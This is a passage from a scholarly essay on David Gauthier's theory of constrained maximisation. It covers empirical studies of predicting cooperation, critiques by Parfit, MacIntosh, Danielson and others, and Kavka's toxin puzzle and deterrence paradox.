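With these abilities, agents do better by being constrained only when more than a third of the population is. At a tenth, constrained maximisers do worse than they would if nobody ever cooperated. Gauthier accepts this, and says that nobody would benefit from being constrained in a world of Fooles. He claims that a community in which most people are disposed to keep fair agreements can sustain itself. So translucency does not make constraint rational for every agent, and the argument gives a lone reformer no reason to become constrained.

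### Can people tell who will cooperate?

Whether actual people meet the condition is partly an empirical question. In *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993), the economist Robert Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had strangers talk in groups of three for half an hour. Each then privately played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with each of the others and predicted what they would do. About 74 per cent of the choices were cooperative. Predictions of cooperation were right about 81 per cent of the time, and predictions of defection about 57 per cent of the time, more than double the 26 per cent expected from picking people at random.

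Gauthier's argument needs more than prediction that beats chance, although people often cite this result in its favour. The percentages imply that players recognised about 89 per cent of the cooperators and mistook about 60 per cent of the defectors for cooperators. If we treat the cooperators as constrained maximisers and the defectors as straightforward ones, and assume that the two people in a pair judge each other independently, $p$ is about 0.89 × 0.89 = 0.79 and $q$ is about 0.6, so $p/q$ is about 1.3. With 74 per cent of the population constrained, Gauthier's illustrative payoffs require about 2.35, so these players were not nearly good enough at spotting defectors.

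The calculation is crude, because a constrained maximiser who distrusted her partner would also have defected. The result also depends on the payoffs. If mutual cooperation were worth 0.9 and mutual defection 0.1, players would gain little extra by cheating and lose a lot by failing to cooperate. $p/q$ would then need to exceed only about 1.17, and the same players would meet that condition. Constraint seems most likely to benefit an agent where the temptation to cheat is small. This supports constraint in everyday life more than it answers the Foole, who was mainly interested in large temptations.

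Later studies have mostly found that people are less able to predict who will cooperate. Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012), in *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, showed people recordings of a television game show that ended in a prisoner's dilemma. On average, viewers rated the contestants who went on to cooperate only 7 percentage points more likely to cooperate than those who went on to defect.

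In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (2013), Manson, Gervais and Kline had groups of three students talk before learning that they would play a prisoner's dilemma. The students predicted each other's choices no better than chance. In *We Can See Inside* (2016), Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay found accurate prediction again when players knew about the game before they talked. Knowing about the game may explain the difference, since players can then discuss it, make promises and watch how others react. But this also suggests that players may be detecting an intention about this particular game, whereas Gauthier needs them to detect a standing disposition.

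None of these experiments involved people who had known each other for years, like Anna and Ben. Neighbours have seen how someone treated the last person who trusted her, and are probably much better than strangers at judging her character. But people who have known each other for a long time usually also have reputations to protect, which gives even a straightforward maximiser a reason to cooperate.

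### Pretending to be constrained

If cooperative people get invited into profitable arrangements, it would be better still to look cooperative and then cheat. Gauthier's condition partly accounts for this, because $q$ measures how often cheats succeed. But $q$ is an average, and some people deceive better than others. In the population with equal numbers of each kind and $p/q$ equal to 4, a constrained maximiser expects 0.433. A straightforward maximiser who could exploit constrained ones more than 30 per cent of the time, instead of the usual 20, would expect more. So by this argument, poor liars should become honest but good liars should stay as they are. Gauthier assumed that Anna is a poor deceiver and Ben a good judge of sincerity, and his argument about her needs both assumptions.

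A defender can reply that the ability to detect cheats can improve, and that constrained maximisers have a strong reason to improve it, since every improvement raises $p$, lowers $q$ or both. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), Frank added that emotions such as guilt and sympathy show in the face and voice and are hard to control. If that is right, the easiest way to look trustworthy may be to become trustworthy. But cheats also have a reason to get better at avoiding detection, and the model doesn't determine which side will gain the advantage.

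Evidence on lie detection suggests that cheats could sometimes escape detection. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo 2006) combined experiments in which more than 24,000 people judged whether others were lying. They were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They believed 61 per cent of the true statements and 53 per cent of the lies, so simply announcing that one is constrained would achieve very little.

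Better lie detection would not solve a further problem. Heath notes that agents need to know how well others can read them, and to know that the others know this. If Ben can read Anna perfectly but she thinks he can't, she has no incentive to change. Gauthier avoids this problem by assuming that Anna knows how well Ben can judge her, which is reasonable for a pair of neighbours but demanding for a society.

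### Are there better dispositions?

A disposition can beat one rival without beating all the others. Holly Smith, in *Deriving Morality from Rationality*, and Peter Danielson, in *Closing the Compliance Dilemma* (both 1991), pressed this point against Gauthier. Suppose some people are unconditional cooperators, who stay silent in the prisoner's dilemma whatever their partners are like. A constrained maximiser expects them to cooperate, so she cooperates and gets 8. Danielson described a rival, the reciprocal cooperator, who cooperates only when the other person would not cooperate otherwise. He confesses when he meets an unconditional cooperator, and gets 10. He still stays silent with constrained maximisers, because they would confess if he did. Among transparent agents, he never does worse than a constrained maximiser, and he does better wherever there are unconditional cooperators to exploit.

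Gauthier could reply that exploitation on this scale would soon teach unconditional cooperators to be more careful, and the advantage would disappear. In any case, a reciprocal cooperator is not a straightforward maximiser, since he passes up the chance to exploit people who would have seen it coming. So Danielson's objection does not refute the claim that an agent can serve its ends better by not maximising act by act. Mintoff believes, though he does not argue for it in detail, that in more realistic populations some disposition other than maximising would still be rational, but that it would not be Gauthier's. This is a serious problem for Gauthier, because he wanted to show that rational agents would be moral, and a disposition to exploit the most generous people one meets is not moral.

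Groups larger than two raise a different problem. Sobel (1993), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, describes a prisoner's dilemma with two constrained players and one straightforward maximiser. Each constrained player gets 2 if all three confess and 3 if only the straightforward maximiser confesses. The constrained players can see that he will confess, but by Gauthier's definition they still stay silent, because 3 is more than 2. He benefits from their restraint and would only do worse by becoming constrained. Sobel returned to the point in *Must Constrained Maximizers Be Uncharitable?* (1996), arguing that Gauthier's definition does not require constrained maximisers to exclude others from the benefits of their cooperation.

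In the flood wall case, a constrained maximiser will pay her $100 if she expects at least 200 of the other 999 villagers to pay. Each payment gives her 50 cents' worth of protection, so 201 payments give her $100.50 worth, which is slightly better than having no wall. The other 799 can keep their money and get the same protection, even if everyone knows their dispositions. Transparency helps constrained maximisers when they can refuse to deal with cheats, but they cannot exclude non-payers from the wall's protection. Gauthier could require constrained maximisers to refuse any arrangement with too many free riders, but then a few stubborn villagers might prevent the wall from being built.

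These objections take the population as given. Gauthier does the same when he has an agent choose the disposition that would suit it best, treating the dispositions of others as fixed. Mintoff finds this inconsistent, because the problem arose from agents who adjust their choices to what they expect others to choose, and there is no obvious reason for them to stop doing so when they choose dispositions. Sobel asks what happens if an agent thinks that its own disposition will influence those of others. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's reasoning may apply only to a single rational actor who enters a population of people following simple rules.

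Gauthier says that the choice of a disposition is only a heuristic device, a way of asking which disposition it is best to have. That makes it less odd to imagine people choosing their characters, but it does not address the assumption of a fixed population. In the example where $p/q$ is 4, each person does best to have whichever disposition, constrained or straightforward, nearly everyone else has. If they all choose at once, each needs to know what the rest will choose. They would all prefer that everyone be constrained, but Gauthier's condition does not show how they could reach that result.

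### Whether it is still the prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists tend to have a more basic complaint. In *Playing Fair* (1994), the economist Ken Binmore accepts that cooperation can be rational for people with visible dispositions, but says that they are then playing a different game. If the prisoners first choose dispositions that their partners can see, their choices are no longer independent, because each one's disposition affects what the partner will do. With transparent agents and the prisoners' payoffs, the game becomes this:

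| | Partner is constrained | Partner is straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| Being constrained gets | 8 | 5 |
| Being straightforward gets | 5 | 5 |

Being constrained is never worse here and sometimes better, so there is no dilemma. An orthodox game theorist would also recommend it, but she would add that anyone still free to choose after her partner had committed himself should confess, as before. On this view, Gauthier has shown that being able to commit oneself visibly is useful, which Schelling had already explained, but not that cooperating in the original game is rational.

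I think most of this objection is correct as a point about games, and the disagreement is about which game matters.

Gauthier asked which disposition best serves an agent's ends, and people already have a character when they meet. Anna's neighbours had formed an opinion of her long before the harvest. Binmore's description fits the prisoners, who are in separate cells and cannot see each other, better than it fits her.

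MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, finds two accounts of constraint in *Morals by Agreement*. On one, becoming a constrained maximiser means acquiring a psychological mechanism that makes an agent cooperate even though she would prefer to defect. On the other, it means coming to prefer cooperating with people who share that preference. If her preferences have changed, so have her payoffs, and she maximises by cooperating. If they haven't, Gauthier still has to explain why her cooperation is rational and not just a useful compulsion.

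Some critics prefer to explain cooperation without any special disposition. In Heath's model, the players meet repeatedly, and an ordinary maximiser cooperates as long as defecting would make others less likely to cooperate with him later. This explains much actual cooperation, but it gives Anna no reason to help Ben before she leaves for Florida.

### Gauthier's revision

Gauthier eventually gave up constrained maximisation. He turned from dispositions to intentions and plans in *Assure and Threaten*, and later proposed in *Twenty-Five On* (2013) that rational agents should agree on Pareto-optimal outcomes. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. Joint confession is not Pareto-optimal, because both prisoners would be better off if both stayed silent.

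Gauthier changed his view as well as the name. "Constrained maximisation" suggests that reason normally requires maximising and that cooperation restricts it, so he had to explain why a maximiser would accept the restriction. On the later view, people who can benefit each other have reason to look for an outcome they could all agree to, and to do their parts in it if they expect the others to do theirs. The agreement also has to be fair. The outcome in which one prisoner confesses and the other stays silent is Pareto-optimal too, since any alternative would be worse for the one who goes free, but nobody would agree to stay silent while the other confesses.

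This makes the theory simpler, but it gives up much of what made the original argument interesting. In 1975 and 1986 Gauthier started from a standard that the Foole accepts, and tried to show that the Foole fails to meet it. If the theory instead assumes from the outset that reason requires people to seek Pareto-optimal agreements, the Foole can reject that standard, and Gauthier needs another way to persuade him.

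The economist Robert Sugden (2016) reads the original theory more modestly, as practical advice, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*. On his reading, the advice to become constrained is good for each person as the world now is, gets better as more people follow it, and benefits everyone if everyone follows it. Sugden compares it with Schelling's advice that two people who want to meet but have not arranged a place should go wherever seems most obvious. Neither piece of advice follows from standard game theory, but people who take it do better than people who don't, and Sugden thinks that neither Gauthier nor Schelling needs to apologise for offering it.

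He also notices that Gauthier moves between discussing perfectly rational actors in an abstract game and guessing how readable and cooperative real people are. The advice depends on those guesses. If most people are fairly decent and easy to read, becoming a constrained maximiser is good advice for someone like Anna. But the studies of prediction suggest that strangers are often hard to read. Where the temptation to cheat is large, someone who followed the advice among strangers could easily end up with less than the Foole.

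## Whether a useful disposition makes its acts rational

Gauthier wanted to show more than that becoming constrained is good advice. Suppose Anna takes the advice, Ben sees that she has changed, and he helps her. A week later her own crop is in, and bringing in Ben's will leave her with 8 instead of 10. Gauthier claimed that it is rational for her to help him even then. The dispute about this is easiest to follow as a conflict between four claims:

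1. It is rational for Anna to be disposed to return help.
2. If it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it, even when one knows that the act will be worse for one.
3. An act is rational only if it serves the agent's ends at least as well as any other act open to her at the time.
4. Returning Ben's help serves Anna's ends less well than staying at home.

The first two claims imply that helping Ben is rational, and the last two imply that it isn't. Everyone in this dispute accepts that Anna should have the disposition, given that she cannot fool Ben. Parfit denies that a useful disposition makes its acts rational (claim 2). Gauthier denies that each act must serve the agent's ends best at the time (claim 3). MacIntosh denies that helping Ben is still worse by Anna's standard (claim 4), because he thinks she should have changed what she wants.

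Gauthier needs claim 2 to get from the rationality of Anna's disposition to the rationality of what she does in Ben's field. But MacIntosh looked in *Morals by Agreement* for an argument that an act is rational if the disposition behind it is, and found only the assertion that this is so.

### The bomb and the coconut

A disposition can be useful at one time and harmful at another, so claim 2 needs to specify when the disposition has to be useful. In *Bombs and Coconuts*, Parfit distinguishes three versions of Gauthier's view:

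- **(A)** If someone acquired a disposition because she reasonably believed that this would make her life go better, it is rational for her to act on it.
- **(B)** If she has reason to believe that acquiring the disposition did make her life go better, it is rational for her to act on it.
- **(C)** If she has reason to believe that having the disposition is making her life go better now, it is rational for her to act on it.

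He tests them by imagining two people on a desert island, each of whom can see exactly what the other is like. One has a bomb, always carries out his threats, and uses them to try to enslave the other. She can stay free only by becoming a threat-ignorer, someone who ignores threats whatever the cost. This is reasonable, because he will see that threatening her is now pointless. But by bad luck, he has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both to pieces unless she gives him a coconut.

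According to (A), it is rational for the threat-ignorer to keep the coconut and die. Gauthier at first accepted this, and wrote in *Morals by Agreement* that "we are unmoved". He later moved to (B), which doesn't require anyone to keep acting on a disposition that has turned out to be a mistake. The threat-ignorer can see that acting on her disposition is about to get her killed, so she no longer has reason to believe that acquiring it made her life go better.

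Parfit then changes the story so that she would have died years ago if she had not become a threat-ignorer, perhaps because she would have obeyed some fatal order. Acquiring the disposition was then good for her on the whole, even if she dies today, so (B) implies that it is rational to refuse. In this version, a rescue party has also just landed on the beach. She will soon be free if she hands over the coconut, so she cannot defend refusing by saying that death is better than slavery. It is hard to see why having once benefited from a disposition should give her a reason to die for it now. Appealing to commitment makes some sense when a person has made a promise and gained from being trusted, but she owes the man with the bomb nothing.

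One might blame her for acquiring such a crude disposition, when she could have decided to ignore all threats except those it would be disastrous to ignore. But then the man with the bomb would have known to make disastrous threats. Gauthier allowed that any such exception might make the disposition less valuable before any threat is made. He also could not welcome such exceptions, because a similar exception for promises would undermine his case for keeping promises.

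Version (C) avoids this problem. Once the threat-ignorer sees that her disposition has become disastrous, she has no reason to think it is good for her, so (C) no longer implies that she should act on it.

### Promises one could secretly break

However, (C) also removes Anna's reason to help Ben. While he is deciding whether to help her, being trustworthy is worth 3 to her. Once he has helped, being trustworthy brings her no further benefit and leaves her 2 worse off. Trustworthiness may still benefit people who are negotiating their next agreement while they carry out the last one, but Anna is about to leave for Florida. Parfit's own example is a promise that someone could break secretly and quickly. It would be best for that person to become self-interested for just long enough to break the promise, and (C) implies that breaking it would then be rational.

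The table shows when each version implies that acting on the disposition is rational.

| Version | Refusing the coconut in the first story | Refusing it when the disposition once saved her life | Keeping a promise one could secretly break |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (B) | No | Yes | Yes |
| (C) | No | No | No |

Gauthier wants a "yes" only in the last column, and none of the versions gives him that.

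*Preference's Progress* (MacIntosh 1991) finds much the same difficulty with other wordings. Gauthier might say that an act is rational if it follows from the disposition that is best overall, or from a commitment that the agent had to make to gain some earlier advantage. But once the other person has cooperated, the best disposition from then on is to defect, and committing oneself to defect secures a further advantage. Each principle therefore implies at first that the agent should cooperate and then, when the time comes, that the agent should defect. MacIntosh concedes that Gauthier could avoid this by counting only the disposition that it was best to adopt before the other person chose. But this amounts to going back to (A), which implies that the threat-ignorer should die for a coconut.

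Gauthier has two ways to resist what (C) implies about promises. He could say that a trustworthy person is unable to drop her disposition temporarily when it suits her, as one passage in *Morals by Agreement* suggests. Parfit answers that being unable to do otherwise would not make her act rational. If the threat-ignorer wants to hand over the coconut but can't bring herself to, and so dies, we might pity her, but we would not call her act rational. Gauthier could also say that nobody can ever count on breaking a promise secretly. That would revive the ancient claim that honesty is always the best policy, but his theory was interesting because it did not depend on that claim.

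### Policies and their side effects

Gauthier gave another argument for claim 2 when he defended nuclear deterrence against the philosopher David Lewis. He argued that the acts a rational policy requires cannot be irrational, because accepting the policy means accepting that one should perform them.

Parfit replies that the policy does not require the acts. Anna gets Ben's help because of the disposition he sees in her, and by the time she has to repay him, her harvest is already in. If repaying him were necessary for her policy to succeed, it could not be bad for her. Repaying him is an unwelcome side effect of a disposition worth having. Someone can accept a medicine without thinking its side effects are good, and Anna can likewise accept that she will help Ben while believing that doing so will be irrational.

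Parfit's most extreme example is the man who takes a drug to make himself immune to a robber's threats. Gauthier thought that the man's mad behaviour was rational because it convinced the robber. So Parfit supposes that the robber saw him take the drug and already knows what it does. The man now burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and this achieves nothing. The act still results from a disposition that is good for him to have, so Gauthier's view implies that it is rational. But even on Hume's account of practical reason, which is permissive about what people may want, a rational agent has to be trying to get what he wants.

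This is a convincing counterexample to claim 2 as it stands, but less damaging to what Gauthier says about Anna. The drugged man's ravings are a by-product of his condition, whereas Anna thinks about what to do and decides to help, and a disposition to return help largely consists in making such decisions. Gauthier could therefore limit claim 2 to dispositions to deliberate in a certain way. That would exclude madness but not the threat-ignorer, who may be thinking quite clearly when she refuses to give up the coconut.

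### Whether a theory is true because it is useful

Gauthier also argued that people do better if they believe his theory, which Parfit calls G, than if they believe the self-interest theory, S. G implies that only dispositions need to maximise, and that an act is rational if it results from a maximising disposition.

Believing G may not be better for anyone. Both theories imply that Anna should become trustworthy if she can, and they disagree only about whether she acts rationally when she then repays Ben. G has an advantage if people find it hard to become disposed to do what they consider irrational. Someone who believes S might need drugs or hypnosis to become trustworthy, whereas someone who believes G could simply decide to be. But a person who starts out believing S would first have to come to believe G, and people can't easily believe something just because believing it would benefit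 them.

Suppose that people can do this and are better off for it. In *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, Darwall (1986) emphasises that Gauthier takes constrained maximisation to be the correct theory of rational conduct, not just the one it is rational to believe. Gauthier's original argument started from S, according to which it is rational to do what is best for oneself. Believing G is best for oneself, so S implies that one should believe G. From this, Gauthier concluded that G is true.

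The same dilemma arises here as for the belief that the hypnotist's clients acquired. The philosopher Shelly Kagan put it to Parfit in a letter. If S is true, G is false because it contradicts S. If S is false, the fact that S implies we should believe G is no evidence for G.

Kagan's dilemma shows that nobody can establish G in this way, but G might still be true. Gauthier later stopped using S as a premise and argued for G directly, but he still needed a way to infer G's truth from the benefits of believing it. He might have said that even scientists can show only that it is rational to believe their theories, and that he had done the same for G. But evidence makes it rational to believe a scientific theory because it bears on whether the theory is true. The fact that a belief would make someone better off is a different kind of reason to hold it, one that has no bearing on whether the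 belief is true.

The missing premise would have to be that if it is in our interests to believe certain acts are rational, they are rational. Gauthier himself rejects this. He imagines a demon who rewards people for holding various beliefs about rationality, and says it would then be rational to hold false ones. Parfit supposes that the demon rewards the belief that nobody acts rationally unless his name is Bertie and he is wearing a pink bow tie. We might all have good reason to acquire this belief, but it would still be false. Even without a demon, one belief about rationality might be useful to some people and a contradictory one useful to others, and they can't both be true.

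Gauthier could retreat to the claim that G is useful to believe. But he would then have to give up his main aim, because he would have shown only that it is useful to believe that keeping promises is always rational.

### Gauthier's better argument

Gauthier's chapter "Rationality and the Rational Aim", in *Reading Parfit* (1997), gives a stronger argument for his position that does not depend on the benefits of believing it. *Assure and Threaten* gives the argument at greater length. One of his complaints about S is that it can make being rational a curse, as it does for Anna. He takes this as a sign that S misdescribes how reasons come from aims.

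Gauthier grants that his opponent's position is consistent, but thinks it owes much of its appeal to a bad comparison between action and belief. A belief is true or false however the believer arrived at it, and good ways of forming beliefs are good because they aim at the truth. If acts were like beliefs, there would be an act that best serves the agent's aim from now on, and good deliberation would be whatever reliably finds it.

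Gauthier denies that individual acts have a standard of this kind. Anna's way of deliberating affects how well she does both through the acts it leads her to choose and through the acts it makes possible, such as sincerely assuring Ben that she will help him. So Gauthier first judges ways of deliberating by all their effects, and then judges an act only by whether the best way of deliberating selects it.

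This is a much better argument than the one Kagan refuted. It doesn't depend on inferring that a belief is true because it is useful, and it directly challenges claim 3, which Parfit mostly takes for granted. Nearly everyone agrees that Anna's reasons come from her ends, but it takes a further argument to show that her reasons for each act must depend on how well that particular act serves those ends.

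Parfit's best reply concerns rationality in belief. Gauthier admits that rational beliefs could be a curse if someone rewarded irrational ones, and he says that no theory could avoid this. Parfit points out that a theory could avoid it by counting any reasoning as rational if it was in the thinker's interests. But this would be a terrible theory, because crazy reasoning does not become rational when someone rewards it. So the fact that rational people sometimes lose out can't be a general objection to a theory of rationality.

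Gauthier can answer that beliefs have to meet the independent standard of truth, but that acts have no standard apart from the agent's aim. If so, paying people to believe nonsense is a poor comparison for Anna's case.

Parfit would say there is such a standard, namely how well the act serves the aim from that moment on. Neither can prove the other wrong about this without assuming his own view of how reasons come from aims.

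Gauthier's complaint also applies to his own theory. He concedes at the end of *Assure and Threaten* that an agent's expectations change over time, and that no account of reasons can guarantee that someone who follows it will do best as judged from every moment. He can claim only that his account makes rational agents worse off less often than S does. If showing that rational people sometimes do worse were enough to refute a theory, it would refute his too.

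### Changing what one wants

Parfit and Gauthier assume that Anna's ends stay the same when her disposition changes, and MacIntosh thinks this is their mistake. He keeps the traditional view that a rational agent maximises act by act, but adds a test for the preferences themselves. A choice is rational if it maximises the satisfaction of the rational preferences the agent has at the time. A set of preferences *P* is rational if having any other set would not satisfy *P* better than having *P* does.

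Anna's original preferences fail this test. If she cares only about the payoffs, Ben will see this and she will get 5. If she also wanted to repay people who had helped her, she would get 8, which is better by the preferences she started with. So she should acquire this new preference if she can. Suppose repaying Ben then matters to her as much as an extra payoff of 3. Helping him is worth 8 + 3 = 11 to her and staying at home is worth 10, so she maximises by helping him.

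She also has no reason to change back once her harvest is in. A constrained maximiser who still had her old preferences would be glad to lose her disposition then. But Anna now wants to repay Ben. If she stopped wanting to, she would not repay him, and she now regards that outcome as worse.

Players in the prisoner's dilemma need more complicated preferences, because neither can wait to see what the other does. MacIntosh considers players who have come to like joint cooperation best. They value it at 40, defecting alone at 30, joint defection at 20 and cooperating alone at 10. If a player thinks her partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect, both of her options have an expected utility of 25, so her new preferences give her no reason to choose one over the other. MacIntosh therefore proposes preferences that also concern what the other person is like. His players want to cooperate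 with people whose preferences match their own, and to defect against anyone who is likely to defect. They also want to defect against people who would cooperate with anybody, so they have the same unattractive feature as Danielson's reciprocal cooperators.

One could object that if Anna helps Ben because she wants to, she is being prudent rather than moral. MacIntosh replies that she had reason to become someone who helps whether or not she wanted to help at first, and that she now cares about helping for its own sake. Hobbes's subjects, in contrast, keep their agreements because they fear punishment.

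MacIntosh's solution is less useful to a defender of S. According to S, Anna's aim is that her own life go as well as possible, and wanting to repay Ben does not make repaying him good for her, unless a good life consists in getting what one wants. A defender of S could say that she has sensibly made herself want something that is bad for her, which is another case of Parfit's rational irrationality. MacIntosh's account works best for instrumental rationality in the broad sense, which does not prescribe any particular ends.

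Even there, it has an awkward implication in the island case. Suppose the threat-ignorer protected herself by coming to care more about defying threats than about staying alive. No other preferences would satisfy this one better, so it seems to pass MacIntosh's test, and she maximises by refusing to hand over the coconut. Gauthier gave up this conclusion when he abandoned (A). MacIntosh could say that she is no more irrational than someone who knowingly dies for a cause he cares about. But she acquired this preference only as a means of staying free, and now she will die for it even though her rescuers have reached the beach. Refusing is a disaster by her original preferences but best by her current ones, and the instruction to serve one's ends does not settle which should count.

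## Intending to do what one will have reason not to do

MacIntosh's Anna gets Ben's help by changing what she wants. If her wants stay the same, she has to persuade him with an intention alone. It is unclear whether she can form one, because she would have to sincerely intend today to do something in a fortnight that she knows she will then have good reason not to do. The farmers' case is a poor test of whether anyone can do this. Anna would let Ben down by not helping him, and many people think that this alone gives her a reason to help. The philosopher Gregory Kavka devised a case in which nobody would be let down.

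### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines an eccentric billionaire who shows someone a vial of toxin. Drinking it would make her painfully ill for a day but would not endanger her life or have any lasting effects. The billionaire will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to get the money, which will be in her bank account hours before the time for drinking, and she is free to change her mind after it arrives.

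If her plan at midnight is to form the intention, collect the money and pour the toxin away, she does not intend to drink it, and the scanner will show that she doesn't. She would gladly be ill for a day for a million dollars, so she might try resolving to drink it. But she already knows that by tomorrow afternoon the money will either be in her account or not, and drinking won't change that, so she will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to.

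The billionaire's terms forbid her to give herself an incentive to drink. Otherwise, she could promise to drink to someone who would never release her from the promise, sign a contract to give everything she owns to her least favourite political party if she doesn't drink, or hire a hitman to kill her if she doesn't. Any of these would give her a reason to drink, and she would end up ill for a day and rich. The terms also forbid her to hire a hypnotist to implant the intention or to make herself forget the relevant facts. As midnight approaches, she can only tell herself that she will drink.

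Kavka thinks that intentions are dispositions to act which are based on reasons for acting, that is, on features of the act or its consequences that the agent values. The million dollars is an excellent reason to have the intention, but it isn't a consequence of drinking, so she cannot form the intention, or can do so only with extreme difficulty. If intentions were instead commands that people give themselves, she would only have to give the command at midnight. In his view, our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as our evidence limits what we can believe.

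This explains her difficulty without removing the conflict behind it. We judge an intention both by its effects and by whether the intended act is rational. These standards usually agree, but here they conflict, so she has to give up acting rationally, having the intention that earns the money, or believing, correctly, that she need not drink to get it.

### The deterrence paradox

Kavka had already found a similar conflict in nuclear deterrence. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) describes a nation that can probably prevent a terrible attack only by intending to retaliate. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent civilians, set back the world's recovery and perhaps add enough fallout to destroy the human race. Suppose the nation's leader wants only to minimise harm to everyone, and her enemy can see what she intends, so bluffing is useless. Intending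 to retaliate serves her end best, but retaliating would only add to the harm. Unlike the woman with the toxin, who knows she will have to decide whether to drink, the leader intends to act only if her nation is attacked, and she hopes it never will be.

Gauthier argued in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984) that it is rational for the leader to retaliate if her threat fails. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) reconstructs the central argument from two premises. The first is that forming the intention to retaliate is rational because it has the highest expected utility. The second is that nobody can rationally intend an irrational act. The argument concludes that retaliating must be rational. Someone who finds pointless retaliation obviously irrational can accept the second premise and conclude instead that the leader cannot rationally form the intention.

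In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, Lewis (1984) argues that the leader should form the intention to retaliate but should not carry it out. Gauthier argues that accepting a policy means accepting the acts it requires. Lewis replies that his two judgements cannot contradict each other because they are about different acts, forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow. Unfortunately, forming the intention may cause the leader to retaliate.

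Lewis considers a more interesting objection in a footnote. To have an intention, a person presumably needs something that would motivate her to carry it out. If that is a desire, carrying out the intention satisfies it and so seems rational after all. Lewis answers that acting on a desire that doesn't cohere with her others is rational only in a minimal sense, because the act doesn't serve her desires as a whole. This also replies to MacIntosh, who thinks the leader should come to prefer retaliating, just as Anna should come to want to repay Ben.

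Lewis doubted that actual nuclear deterrence had anything to do with the paradox. There is no paradox if a country can deter attack by bluffing, by making retaliation automatic or by leaving the enemy unsure what will happen. If the paradoxical case does arise, he seems right that his two judgements are consistent, but they don't explain how the leader could form the intention he says she should form. If Kavka is right about intentions, a clear-headed leader who agrees with Lewis will have as much trouble forming it as the woman with the toxin has forming hers.

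Gauthier's position avoids this difficulty but has another serious one, which Vorobej (1986) raised in *Gauthier on Deterrence*. The leader's best disposition changes from retaliating to not retaliating once an attack has happened. Gauthier had anticipated this objection and said that the leader already took the risk of failure into account when she formed the intention, so considering it again would count it twice. But as MacIntosh points out, the intention no longer has any chance of preventing the attack, as it did when she formed it, and only the harm is left. Ten years later, Gauthier gave up his defence of retaliation for much the same reason.

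### Which commitments to keep

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier judges ways of deliberating by all their effects, but Anna also needs a way to decide which of her commitments to keep.

She can't sincerely assure Ben that she will return his help if she thinks she will have a better reason to stay at home, because she will then expect to stay at home. This is true even if she thinks she has some reason to help him. She also can't treat the reason to help as stronger today and weaker in two weeks, because she would already know about the change. She might give a sincere assurance and later break it, but she can't plan to do both, because the assurance would then be insincere.

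Gauthier bases his answer on intentional compatibility. An act is intentionally compatible with what an agent has already done if she could have performed each of her earlier acts while consciously intending this one. Staying at home is intentionally compatible with having bought a plane ticket to Boston, because someone can buy a ticket while intending to stay at home. But Anna could not have given Ben a sincere assurance while intending to stay at home, so staying at home is not intentionally compatible with giving it.

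The simplest rule would allow only compatible acts, but it would bind people to foolish promises. Suppose someone sincerely promises to meet a friend tomorrow no matter what, forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for a very important interview. If her absence would only slightly inconvenience the friend, Gauthier thinks it is clearly rational to break the promise.

The alternative of exempting people from any commitment that was irrational to make exempts too many people. A buyer might offer $100 for an object when she should know that the seller would take $50. That offer was irrational, so the exemption would let her take the object and pay nothing. But a seller who knew that she reasoned this way would refuse to deal with her, and she would lose a purchase that was worth making even at $100.

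So the test should not depend on whether she made the best possible commitment. It should depend on whether she is better off than she would have been with no commitment at all. In outline, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. She checks whether any of the acts now open to her is intentionally incompatible with something she has done. If none is, she chooses whatever will make her life go best from now on.
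2. If some are, she finds the best of the compatible acts and estimates how well her life would go if she did it.
3. She estimates how well her life would have gone if she had made neither this commitment nor any alternative to it.
4. If the life in step 2 is at least as good as the life in step 3, she does the compatible act. If it is worse, her commitment has proved foolish, and she chooses the best of all the acts now open to her.

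Step 3 concerns a past that did not happen, so it need not correspond to anything the buyer can still do. A foolish commitment may still be worth keeping for other reasons. For example, if breaking her word would do more than $100 of damage to her reputation, she should pay.

Gauthier also applies the test to a threat. Two farmers share a lane to the public road, and the one further along decides to stop helping maintain it. He reasons that his neighbour needs her stretch and will maintain it anyway. She threatens to let the lane go to ruin unless he keeps contributing, although she would rather maintain it alone than have no usable lane.

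| Commitment | If she keeps it | If she had made none | What the test recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's assurance to Ben | She gets 8 | She gets 5 | Help Ben |
| Intending to drink the toxin | A million dollars and a day's illness | Neither | Drink it |
| Offering $100 for an object worth at least that to her | She has the object and pays $100 | She has her $100 and no object | Pay |
| Threatening to stop maintaining the lane | Nobody maintains it | She maintains it alone | Maintain it |

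### Whether it is rational to drink

Many people find it absurd that someone who already has the money should make herself ill. Gauthier replies that it would be mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin. Suppose she could prove her intention to the billionaire by spending the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in her mouth and a timer that would release the toxin. Most people would accept both the miserable night and the day's illness for a million dollars. But making up her mind to drink is a better means to the same end, because it would get her the money without the miserable night.

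His opponents can agree that it would be best for her to make up her mind to drink, if she could, and still deny that drinking is rational once the money has arrived. Levy (2009) takes this position in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*. He first considers the idea that her intention was a promise to herself. Such a promise would not morally oblige her to drink, since she made it only to get rich. It might give her a practical reason to drink, but that reason rests on her own interests, and she now serves them better by not drinking.

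Gauthier argues instead by comparing courses of action. The agent does better by intending to drink and then drinking than by doing neither. She would do better still by forming the intention and then changing her mind. According to Levy, Gauthier replies that nobody can plan to do this, because someone who plans to change her mind doesn't have the intention.

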